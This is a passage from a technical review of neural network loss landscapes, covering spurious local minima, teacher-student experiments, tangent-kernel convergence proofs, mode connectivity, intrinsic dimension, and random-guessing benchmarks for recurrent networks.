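A single unit can have far more traps when it has more inputs. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in 1996 that the loss of one unit can have many bad local minima on suitable data. One such dataset consists of ten copies of the two-example problem, given to a unit with 20 inputs and no bias. The inputs are arranged in ten pairs. Each pair has its own two examples, in which its inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 1), the targets are 1 and 2, and all other inputs are zero. The two weights of a pair then act as w and b, and the loss is the average of ten separate losses. Each of these has the four kinds of minimum in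 the table, so the unit has 4¹⁰, or about a million, kinds of minimum, only one of which is global. The chance that no pair starts dead is about one in 390.

### A bad minimum at every width

A ReLU network with biases can also get stuck without dead units, on any set of training examples that a linear function cannot fit. If the biases are large enough, every hidden unit is on for every example. The network's output on those examples is then a linear function of the input, and it remains one after any small change to the weights. If that function is the best linear fit, no small change can lower the loss.

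This argument works for any number of hidden units. A ReLU network for XOR has such a minimum when all its hidden units are on, its output weights are zero and its output bias is 0.5. The loss there is 0.25, although two hidden units can solve XOR exactly. Hamey's proof that XOR has no local minima applies to sigmoid units, which have no linear segment, so it doesn't contradict this.

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, sampled the XOR loss landscape. They used ELU units, which pass positive signals through unchanged and level off at −1 for negative ones. Their random walks moved each weight in its downhill direction by a random amount, and they calculated the Hessian at each point visited. They found local minima at three loss levels with two hidden units, at two levels with four units, and no local minima with 20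 units. With two or four units per layer, adding layers did not change the number of levels.

The minimum with all units on still exists in the network with 20 ELU units, because ELU is also linear for positive inputs. It is flat in many directions, so a test that requires positive curvature does not count it. The samples are therefore evidence that extra units make traps harder to find, but not that the traps are gone. Theorems that prove a bad minimum exists don't show that training reaches it, and a minimum that training never reaches does no harm.

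### Learning from a network of the same size

The examples so far use hand-picked data or unlikely starting points. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoided both. One network, the teacher, produces the targets, and a second network, the student, learns to imitate it. Both have one hidden layer without biases, and all output weights are 1:

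student: ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

teacher: ReLU(v₁·x) + … + ReLU(vₖ·x)

The inputs are standard normal, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the loss is averaged over all possible inputs. A student with n = k units can reach zero loss by copying the teacher. The units have no bias, so any unit with nonzero weights is on for half of the inputs and cannot be dead.

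Safran and Shamir proved that this loss has bad local minima when student and teacher both have k units, for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a high loss, then proved by computer that a true minimum lay nearby. Suppose that at the stopping point w the gradient is no longer than ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ, and the third derivatives in every direction stay below B. Moving a distance t in any direction u then gives

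F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

For instance, with ε = 10⁻⁹, λ = 0.01 and B = 10, the right-hand side at t = 10⁻⁶ is greater than F(w). The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the lowest loss in the ball it encloses occurs at an interior point, which is a local minimum. This minimum is bad because the loss cannot fall to zero over such a short distance. The arithmetic was done at guaranteed precision to exclude rounding errors.

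The result also holds for any larger number of inputs. When the number of inputs is large, it holds for nearly all teachers with random weights, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to find the global minimum.

These minima trap most runs of the larger networks. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 random starts for each network size. The table gives the share of runs that reached the global minimum.

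| Teacher units | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of the same width | 86.1% | 66.4% | 45.1% | 21.8% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Student with one extra unit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 91.4% | 75.4% | 57.5% | 44.2% |

Larger networks do worse here because the teacher grows along with the student. An extra unit helps at every size, but the share of successful runs still falls as the teacher grows. In Safran and Shamir's own runs, with up to 20 units, students with at least two extra units never got trapped.

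### Units that point the wrong way

Huang and colleagues also worked out what the traps look like. For normally distributed inputs, the loss depends only on the dot products between weight vectors, so they could describe training with equations for those dot products and solve for the points where training stops. The equations hold for any number of inputs.

The final losses of the 10,000 runs clustered at a few distinct levels. Each level corresponds to the number of student units that point away from the teacher units they should match. The identity

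ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z

helps to explain why such a unit gets stuck. If a student unit points exactly opposite to a teacher unit v, its output is right except for a missing linear term, v·x. The student's other units can supply part of this term by leaning towards v. Once they have done so, the errors balance and the gradient is zero. The wrong-way unit then has no slope to turn it round, and the other units cannot straighten up without raising the loss.

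For a teacher with 17 units, the runs ended as follows:

| Wrong-way units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The remaining runs ended outside these groups. Adding one unit eliminates the minima with a single wrong-way unit, but some minima with two or more remain stable. These are new arrangements that use the extra unit, so adding an idle unit to a minimum of the smaller network does not produce them. The share of runs that reach the global minimum with two extra units is uncertain. For that case, the paper's comparison of training methods gives 77.5 per cent with ordinary gradient descent and 99.5 per cent when the output weights are also trained.

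To test stability, Huang and colleagues placed a student at one of the bad minima and added a little random noise to its weights. A student with the same width as the teacher stayed close to the minimum. When they added an idle unit before the noise, the noise activated the unit and the student escaped. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir had proved in 2021 that splitting a unit can turn such a minimum into a saddle with negative curvature.

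The traps come partly from the shape of the ReLU function. Huang and colleagues also found wrong-way units with leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of negative signals through, but saw none in a few runs with a smooth S-shaped function. All these experiments use one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and unlimited data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often image or language models get trapped.

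### What a skip connection changes

If the missing term is linear, a direct linear link from the inputs to the output should be able to supply it. Such a link is a simple form of skip connection. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, proved in October that this works in one class of networks. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

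Write sᵢ for the strength of student unit i, which is its output weight times the length of its input weights, and wᵢ for its direction. Let tₖ and vₖ be the same for the teacher. The loss then splits into two parts:

loss = centred loss + ⅛‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖²

The centred loss is the loss when both networks use |z|/2 in place of ReLU. The second part of the loss measures the mismatch between the networks' linear terms. If the teacher is a single unit and the student points in exactly the opposite direction, the centred loss is 0 and the mismatch contributes ⅛ × 4 = 0.5. A skip connection with the right weights removes the mismatch, leaving only the centred loss, which is the same whether a unit points forwards or backwards because |z| = |−z|.

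The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases and normally distributed inputs. The teacher's output weights must be positive and its weight vectors must lie in one plane. If the student has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative output weights fits the teacher exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the weight vectors need not lie in one plane, but their proof depends on the order of directions around a circle. The theorem therefore does not yet apply to the 17 perpendicular vectors of the previous experiment.

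Without the skip connection, extra width may not help. Zimmermann and colleagues built a teacher with two inputs and three units of strength 1, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees, for which the loss has a bad local minimum at every student width from three upwards. This is compatible with the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which extra units helped, because those experiments measured how often training gets trapped, while Zimmermann and colleagues prove only that a bad minimum exists. Their theorem also does not establish that gradient descent with a skip connection reaches the global minimum. They checked their results in Lean.

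### Minima that only a finite sample has

The teacher-student results concern the loss averaged over all possible inputs, but real training uses a finite sample. For smooth losses, if the averaged loss has a good landscape, the loss on a large enough sample usually does too. Losses with corners, such as those of ReLU networks, can behave differently.

Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, give a one-line illustration from November. Suppose the average loss is −t², which has a maximum at t = 0, and the sample adds a small error α|t|, where α is the mean of n standard normal numbers:

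H(t) = −t² + α|t|

When α is positive, the corner creates a local minimum at t = 0, a dent with rims at t = ±α/2. With a sample of 10,000, α is typically about 0.01, so the dent is 0.005 wide on each side and 0.000025 deep. A larger sample makes the dent smaller, but the probability that it exists stays at one half.

They proved that the same happens in robust phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector x* from squared measurements. The loss is the average of |(a·x)² − (a·x*)²| over random measurement vectors a. When the average is taken over all possible a, the only local minima are the correct answers x* and −x*. But for any fixed dimension of at least four, the loss on a finite sample has a bad local minimum with a probability that stays above 0.136 as the sample grows. The expected number of bad minima increases with the sample size, and they lie close to the saddles of the loss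 averaged over all a.

In simulations with four dimensions, more than half of the samples had at least one bad local minimum. But in 100 dimensions, a noisy version of gradient descent started near the saddles recovered the vector in a high share of runs once there were more than about four measurements per dimension. The minima are evidently easy to miss or escape. The result is a reason for caution about a method of proof, but it doesn't measure how ReLU networks train, because phase retrieval is not a neural network problem.

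Zimmermann and colleagues also extended their theorem to finite samples, but only for settings that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance. This condition excludes tiny dents like the one in H(t) once the sample is large enough. The researchers leave open whether ordinary bad minima can remain.

### When duplicated units form a trap

With their three-unit teacher, wider students get stuck at points where units are duplicated. As the previous section described, splitting a unit with output weight a into two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a turns a critical point of the smaller network into a line of critical points, one for each γ. A short calculation shows which parts of the line are local minima.

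Move the copies' input weights apart, the first by (1 − γ)u and the second by −γu. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ) uᵀBu

Here B is the average over the examples of a·σ″(w·x)·ℓ′·xxᵀ, where σ″ is the second derivative of the unit's function and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. Suppose the smaller network was at a local minimum. If uᵀBu is positive for every nonzero u, the points on the line with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima, because moving the copies apart there raises the loss. If uᵀBu is negative for every nonzero u, the points with γ below 0 or above 1 are local minima instead. If it takes both signs, the whole line consists of saddles. At the bad minimum of the three-unit teacher, one student unit passes a similar curvature test, so it can be split into any number of copies to make a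 wider student that is still trapped.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by training networks with one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs. When the networks had no biases, 10 to 30 per cent of runs with more than one hidden unit ended on a stable stretch with duplicated units, but almost none did when the networks had biases. In networks with several outputs or layers, such a stretch must meet a further condition to be stable, which makes these traps even rarer.

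### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found another structure that runs parallel to these lines. Along it, the input weights of two units become more and more similar, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

The two units are in effect calculating a derivative. Let their input weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1, and give them output weights of a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε). As ε shrinks,

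(a/2ε)·[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] → a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x)

With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output weights are 50 and −50. The limit is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that opens or closes depending on w·x. No pair of ordinary units with finite weights computes this function exactly, so a network that benefits from the gated unit keeps moving down the channel.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starts on several regression tasks. They counted a run as being in a channel if its weights had become very large, two units had nearly parallel input weights, and more than 90 per cent of the final movement was along the channel. A substantial share of runs met these criteria, and more did when the target function was rough. Their losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel is not necessarily bad. In one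 example with two units, the best possible solution lies at the end of a channel.

Most training methods never get far along such a channel. The slope along the channel shrinks in proportion to ε³, while the curvature across it grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent with learning rate η stalls once that curvature reaches 2/η, the edge of stability described earlier, so a learning rate a hundred times smaller lets ε get only about ten times smaller. A small penalty on the size of the weights also stops the movement.

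A training run that stalls in a channel looks like it has reached a flat local minimum with ordinary finite weights. Martinelli and colleagues could tell the difference because the loss kept falling when they used precise solvers and repeatedly halved ε, letting training continue after each halving. They have not proved in general that the channels end in minima at infinity. They also expect channels in the fully connected layers of large models, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

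## Why wider networks are easier to train (from 2018)

In the teacher-student experiments, one or two extra hidden units let far more runs reach the global minimum. In 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent from a random start drives the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough. That year, two groups also found paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Both results depend on spare parameters, which change the shape of the set of solutions.

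### Exact fits are not isolated points

The two-weight linear network with the loss (ab − 1)² fits exactly when ab = 1. This is one equation with two unknowns, so the exact fits form a curve. At (1, 1), the loss has a curvature of 4 across the curve and 0 along it.

The same count works for larger networks. With D parameters, one output and n examples, an exact fit satisfies n equations in D unknowns. If the equations are independent near a solution, the solutions around it form a set of D − n dimensions. The digit classifier has more equations than unknowns, since ten outputs for each of 60,000 images give 600,000 equations in only 23,860 parameters.

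The curve ab = 1 has two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses a point where ab = 0 and the loss is 1. A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and it stays exactly 1 during each of these moves:

| Move | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
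| Prepare the idle unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift the work to it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the first unit round | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift the work back | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reset the second unit | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

### The tangent kernel

A large set of exact fits does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches one. To prove that it does, researchers followed the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let uᵢ be the output on example i, yᵢ its target, and ½Σ(uᵢ − yᵢ)² the loss. With very small steps, the weights move at a velocity of Σⱼ(yⱼ − uⱼ)∇uⱼ. Each output then changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times this velocity, which gives

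du/dt = H(y − u), with Hᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ·∇uⱼ

The matrix H has one row and one column per example, however many parameters the network has. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the network's output on example j also changes its output on example i. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the function that produces these entries.

Write e = y − u for the vector of errors and λ for the smallest eigenvalue of H. Then

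d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀHe ≤ −2λ‖e‖²

As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above a fixed positive λ, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt). The squared length of the gradient is eᵀHe, which is at least λ‖e‖², so the gradient cannot vanish until the error does. This bound is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = λ. Classical proofs assume it everywhere, whereas the new proofs derive it for the region training passes through. H can have a positive smallest eigenvalue only if the network has at least as many parameters as examples.

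For the loss ½(ab − 1)², H is the single number a² + b², which is zero only at the saddle point at the origin. With very small steps, a² − b² never changes, so if training starts at (a, b) = (1, 0), H never falls below 1 and the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Training ends at about (1.27, 0.79), where H is 2.24.

The remaining task is to show that H stays away from zero in a real network, and this is where width comes in. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately linear in the weights:

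f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

If this approximation were exact, the gradients would never change, H would be constant and the squared error would be convex. The approximation is good for wide networks because each weight has to move only a little. Suppose a network has m hidden units, its output is (1/√m)Σaᵣbᵣ, and every weight has a size of about 1. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by about 1/(2√m), which is 0.5 with one unit and 0.005 with 10,000. H is the average of aᵣ² + bᵣ² over the units, so it also hardly changes when m is large.

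Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth units. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel takes a fixed value at the random start and keeps it throughout training. If the inputs lie on a sphere and the unit's function is not a polynomial, the kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite, and training converges to a global minimum. In their equations, each component of the error decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so components with small eigenvalues can take a very long time to remove.

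### How wide a network the proofs need

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges for finite-width networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They assumed that no two inputs are parallel, which guarantees that the kernel averaged over random weights has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ₀.

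The argument looks circular because the kernel stays stable if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error shrinks fast, and the error shrinking fast requires a stable kernel. We can avoid this circularity by supposing that some unit's weights eventually move a distance R and examining the time before any unit's weights have moved that far.

1. A ReLU network's kernel depends only on which units are on for which examples. A unit can switch on or off for an example only if its starting weighted sum was within R of zero, which few were. If R is of order λ₀/n² or less, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
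2. The length of the error vector then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2).
3. A unit's weights move at a speed of at most √(n/m) times that length, which starts at about √n. Over the whole of training they travel at most about 2n/(λ₀√m).
4. If this distance is less than R, no unit ever gets that far, so the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 for good.

Setting 2n/(λ₀√m) below λ₀/n² gives a width m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, the figure in the theorem.

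Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks, convolutional and residual networks, and minibatch training. They showed that the landscape is almost convex in a large neighbourhood of the random start, but concede that the widths they need are too large for practice. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required widths. The last column of the table shows only the power of n, not other factors such as depth.

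| Proof | Network | Width grows like | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | n⁶ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep | n²⁴ | 5 × 10¹¹⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep | n⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Later proofs require much smaller networks. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that gradient descent converges once the number of parameters exceeds the square of the number of training examples. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 3.6 billion parameters, or about 4.6 million hidden units in one layer. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) proves convergence for deep ReLU networks whose width grows linearly with the number of training examples.

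In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) checked a complete version of the argument in Lean for one hidden layer of tanh units and calculated the required widths with all constants included. For 16 random data points with eight inputs each, the theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units. A few hundred million are enough to bring the initial kernel close to its average, and the rest are needed only to keep it there during training. By contrast, Matena and Raffel's construction fits 16 points in general position with four ReLU units. The tangent-kernel theorems therefore explain why extremely wide networks train, but only suggest an explanation for networks of practical size.

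The theorems also put almost no conditions on the labels, so they cover random labels as well as true ones. A wide enough network will fit a sample of parity examples without being able to predict the parity of a new input. The proofs show that training reaches low loss, but they don't show that the resulting network does well on new data.

### Real networks change their features

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the hidden units compute almost the same thing at the end of training as at the start. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that if the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects what it learns, and conclude that "this cannot be the crux of deep learning". *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the kernel regime as a theory of fixed features. Outside the kernel regime, the hidden units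 change substantially, and a proof has to track those changes.

The sharpness measurements described earlier support the objection. With frozen features, the curvature of the loss could change only by a small factor, but in Cohen, Kaur and colleagues' VGG network it rose more than 350-fold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cite follow-up work proving that three-layer residual networks can efficiently learn functions that no kernel method can.

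Proofs that allow the features to change during training give weaker guarantees. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one very wide block near the output, and its learning rate does not have to shrink as the network widens. It proves that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. Such points are global minima apart from an exceptional set, but the theorem does not establish that gradient descent always avoids that set.

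### Low-loss paths between trained networks

If solutions form large connected sets, it should be possible to move from one trained network to another without the loss rising. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). They trained two networks from different random starts, fixed them as the ends of a curve, and used one middle point to control its shape. At each step, they picked a random place on the curve and moved the middle point to lower the loss there. The table compares the worst test error on this curve with the worst on a straight line between the two networks.

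| Network and task | One trained network | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an error of 90 per cent is no better than guessing. Combining the predictions of the network at one end of the curve with those of a network partway along it lowers the error as much as combining two independently trained networks, so the networks along the curve are not just rescaled copies of its ends.

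Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of settings between two trained networks and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain so that it could not slide to either end. The barriers shrank as networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the test error along the path rose by 2.2 percentage points for the narrowest one-layer convolutional network, by 1.4 for one eight times as wide, and by 0.2 for a network with 100 layers.

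XOR shows how spare units create such paths. The ReLU network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) fits XOR exactly, and so does the same network with its two hidden units exchanged. Halfway along the straight line between these two settings, both units have a bias of −½ and an output weight of −½. The outputs are 0, −½, −½ and −1½ instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 1.69. Draxler and colleagues point out that a third hidden unit makes the exchange possible without any error. The spare unit first copies the second unit's input weights and bias, then gradually takes over its output weight. The second unit, whose output weight is now 0, copies the first and takes over its output weight in the same way. The first unit then does the same with the spare unit, whose output weight returns to 0.

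Huang and Deng describe a theorem by Nguyen about sufficiently overparameterised deep networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. In these networks, any two parameter settings with loss at most c are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds c. Some path therefore leads from every bad setting to a global minimum without the loss rising above its starting value. ReLU networks still have bad minima at every width, but these are flat, so the path can start level. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent, which uses only the local slope, would follow such a path.

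Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* that a low-loss region with many dimensions connects several trained networks, rather than only narrow paths.

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks while varying their width, the batch size, and the amount and quality of the data. Narrow networks, and networks trained on data with many wrong labels, often had high loss barriers between solutions, even along the best curve the researchers could find. This happened even where the training loss was low and nearly flat around each solution, so examining the area around one solution would not have revealed the barrier. Test accuracy was best where solutions were well connected.

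The search method also affects how connected the landscape looks. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on handwritten digits. Solutions from stochastic gradient descent had lower barriers between them than solutions from a quasi-Newton method, which uses curvature to choose its steps. When run for long enough, the quasi-Newton method found deeper and more isolated minima that did worse on new data. The paths found in 2018 therefore describe the part of the landscape that stochastic gradient descent visits, which may not be typical of the whole.

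### Matching the hidden units

In the XOR example, the two settings become identical once the exchange of hidden units is undone, which suggests that much of the barrier on a straight line comes from the order of the units. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the straight line between two independently trained networks generally has low loss after one network's units are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this for some networks in 2023 with simple matching algorithms, but *BUMP* (2026) notes that their networks had to be 16 to 32 times wider than the standard ones.

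One explanation was that wide networks offer more possible orderings of their neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found instead that widening alone, with no reordering, makes a low-loss straight line between two trained networks much more likely. In a very wide layer, the two networks hardly interfere with each other, so the averaged network's output matches that of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of both. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) attributes this to the two networks using different directions in the same wide layer.

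Tests on language models are recent. Reordering a transformer's units leaves its output unchanged, and so does rotating some of its internal signals and undoing the rotation in the next layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus and colleagues, 2025) accounted for both symmetries and found straight paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) developed a matching method for models that send each input to a few specialised subnetworks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) found curved paths in generative models, but noted that nearly all earlier evidence came from classifiers.

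Without matching, the loss still usually rises along a straight line between independently trained networks. In *Flat oceans* (2026), most pairs of networks that continued training from the same checkpoint had low loss all the way between them, while independently trained pairs had much larger barriers. The GPT-2 results make it plausible that larger language models are connected in the same way, but GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than the largest models of 2026.

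### How many directions training needs

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how much of the parameter space training actually needs. They fixed a random start θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trained only the d numbers z in

θ = θ₀ + Pz

All D parameters still change, but only within a random d-dimensional slice of parameter space. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90 per cent of a normally trained network's performance, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

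Geometry explains why this works. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but usually hits a plane. In D dimensions, a random flat slice of d dimensions usually meets a flat solution set of s dimensions if d + s is at least D. In a test problem, Li and colleagues split 1,000 parameters into ten groups of 100 and required each group to add up to a given number. The solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions, and training succeeded once d reached 10.

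| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Simulated walking | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Atari game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

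Li and colleagues then trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on the digits. The number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation may be noise. Nearly every extra parameter therefore added one dimension to the set of solutions and left the difficulty of the task about the same.

These numbers are for a modest standard of accuracy. On the digits, the threshold is roughly 90 per cent, and a plain linear classifier already reaches 88. The true dimension may also be lower than the measured one, because training in the slice may fail even when a solution exists there. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues could say only that the dimension was above 500,000.

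Even when the intrinsic dimension is small, exhaustive search is infeasible for every task in the table except the pendulum. A grid over the 750-dimensional slice has 10^750 points with ten values per direction and about 10^226 with two. The pendulum needs only four directions, so a grid with ten values for each has 10,000 points. Every other task needs at least 290 directions, and a grid over 290 directions has about 10^87 points even with two values for each.

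### What width does to exhaustive search

A grid with ten values per parameter has about 10^39,760 points for Li and colleagues' smallest network for the digits and 10^959,610 for their largest. The number of settings that work also grows enormously, so the length of a search that stops at the first good setting depends on the solution density, the fraction of settings that work.

The dimension of the solution set does not determine the density, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of volume. Suppose each parameter is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and a setting works if its parameters sum to within 0.1 of a target. The exact solutions satisfy one equation, regardless of the number of parameters.

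| Parameters | Share that works, target 1 | Share that works, target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Extra parameters spread the sum over a wider range, so fewer draws land near a target of 1, but they also make a target of 3 reachable. Widening a network can likewise make working settings rarer or make them possible, depending on the task, the architecture and the distribution of the draws. To find out which effect is larger, one has to draw random settings at several widths and count how many work.

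## Does random guessing find networks as good as gradient descent does? (1996, then from 2021)

Counting how many random settings work shows whether guessing would finish in a practical amount of time, but not whether the resulting network does as well on new data as one trained by gradient descent. Guessing might find an excellent network but take too long to be practical, or finish in seconds with a network that has learned nothing useful.

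### Six guesses against 1,600 trials

In the 1990s, several groups looked for better ways to train recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and feed their outputs back in at the next step. Gradient descent had trouble when an early element mattered hundreds of steps later, so the groups proposed other methods and compared them on a few standard tasks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, found that random guessing solved the same tasks faster than the proposed methods did. They called a task "trivial" if random guessing could solve it quickly.

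Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio describe the experiments in full in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999). They drew every weight uniformly between −100 and 100 and ran the network on 100 training sequences, each 500 to 600 elements long. If the final output was within 0.1 of the target for every sequence, they stopped and tested the network on 100 new sequences. Otherwise they drew new weights.

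The easiest task, called the latch problem, shows why this worked. A single unit with state s reads inputs x and updates its state to

s(new) = tanh(w·s + x)

The first input depends on the class of the sequence, and all later inputs are random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The final state must still show the class. The search has to find three numbers, w and the first input for each class. With w = 5, the state settles near 1 or −1, and a single noisy input would have to be 11 standard deviations from zero to change the state's sign. Nearly any larger w works too. Getting the signs of the three numbers right is almost enough, which happens in one draw out of eight, and guessing took 6 draws on average.

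The strong weight that makes the task easy to guess also makes it hard for gradient descent. Each step back in time multiplies the slope by w(1 − s²), which is about 0.0009 at w = 5, so after 500 steps the slope with respect to the first input is smaller by a factor of about 10^1,500.

| Task | Guesses, on average | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, three free numbers | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Latch, fixed first inputs | 22 | not reported |
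| Two sequences, one informative element | 718 | not reported |
| Two sequences, three informative elements | 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Parity | 2,906 | 3,400 trials, with 12% errors |
| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | about the same as without noise |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 182 | 23,000 to 46,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 2 | 1,511 | 77,000 to 200,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 4 | 13,833 | 46,000 to 210,000 sequences |

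The Tomita grammars are simple rules that a string made from two symbols either obeys or breaks. The guess counts are only roughly comparable with the counts in earlier work on the grammars, because one guess can involve testing a network on up to 100 sequences, while the earlier work counted single sequences. For the parity task, Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that a guess took half as much time as a trial of the rival method.

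Gradient descent fails on functions like the parity of several hundred inputs. A recurrent network needs only a few weights to compute parity, because it uses the same weights to update one stored bit at every step. The number of random guesses depended less on how many weights a network had than on how many of them had to be right. One network with ten hidden units and about 40 weights solved noise-free parity in 250 guesses on average, about as many as it would take if only eight weights had to have the right sign.

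Guessing did worse when the weights had to be precise. In the harder two-sequence task, the network must recognise a pattern of three real numbers and then remember the result. Guessing needed 68,000 guesses, compared with 2,900 trials for the best earlier method, although each trial took much longer than a guess. Adding noise to the inputs of the parity task multiplied the number of guesses needed by 14.

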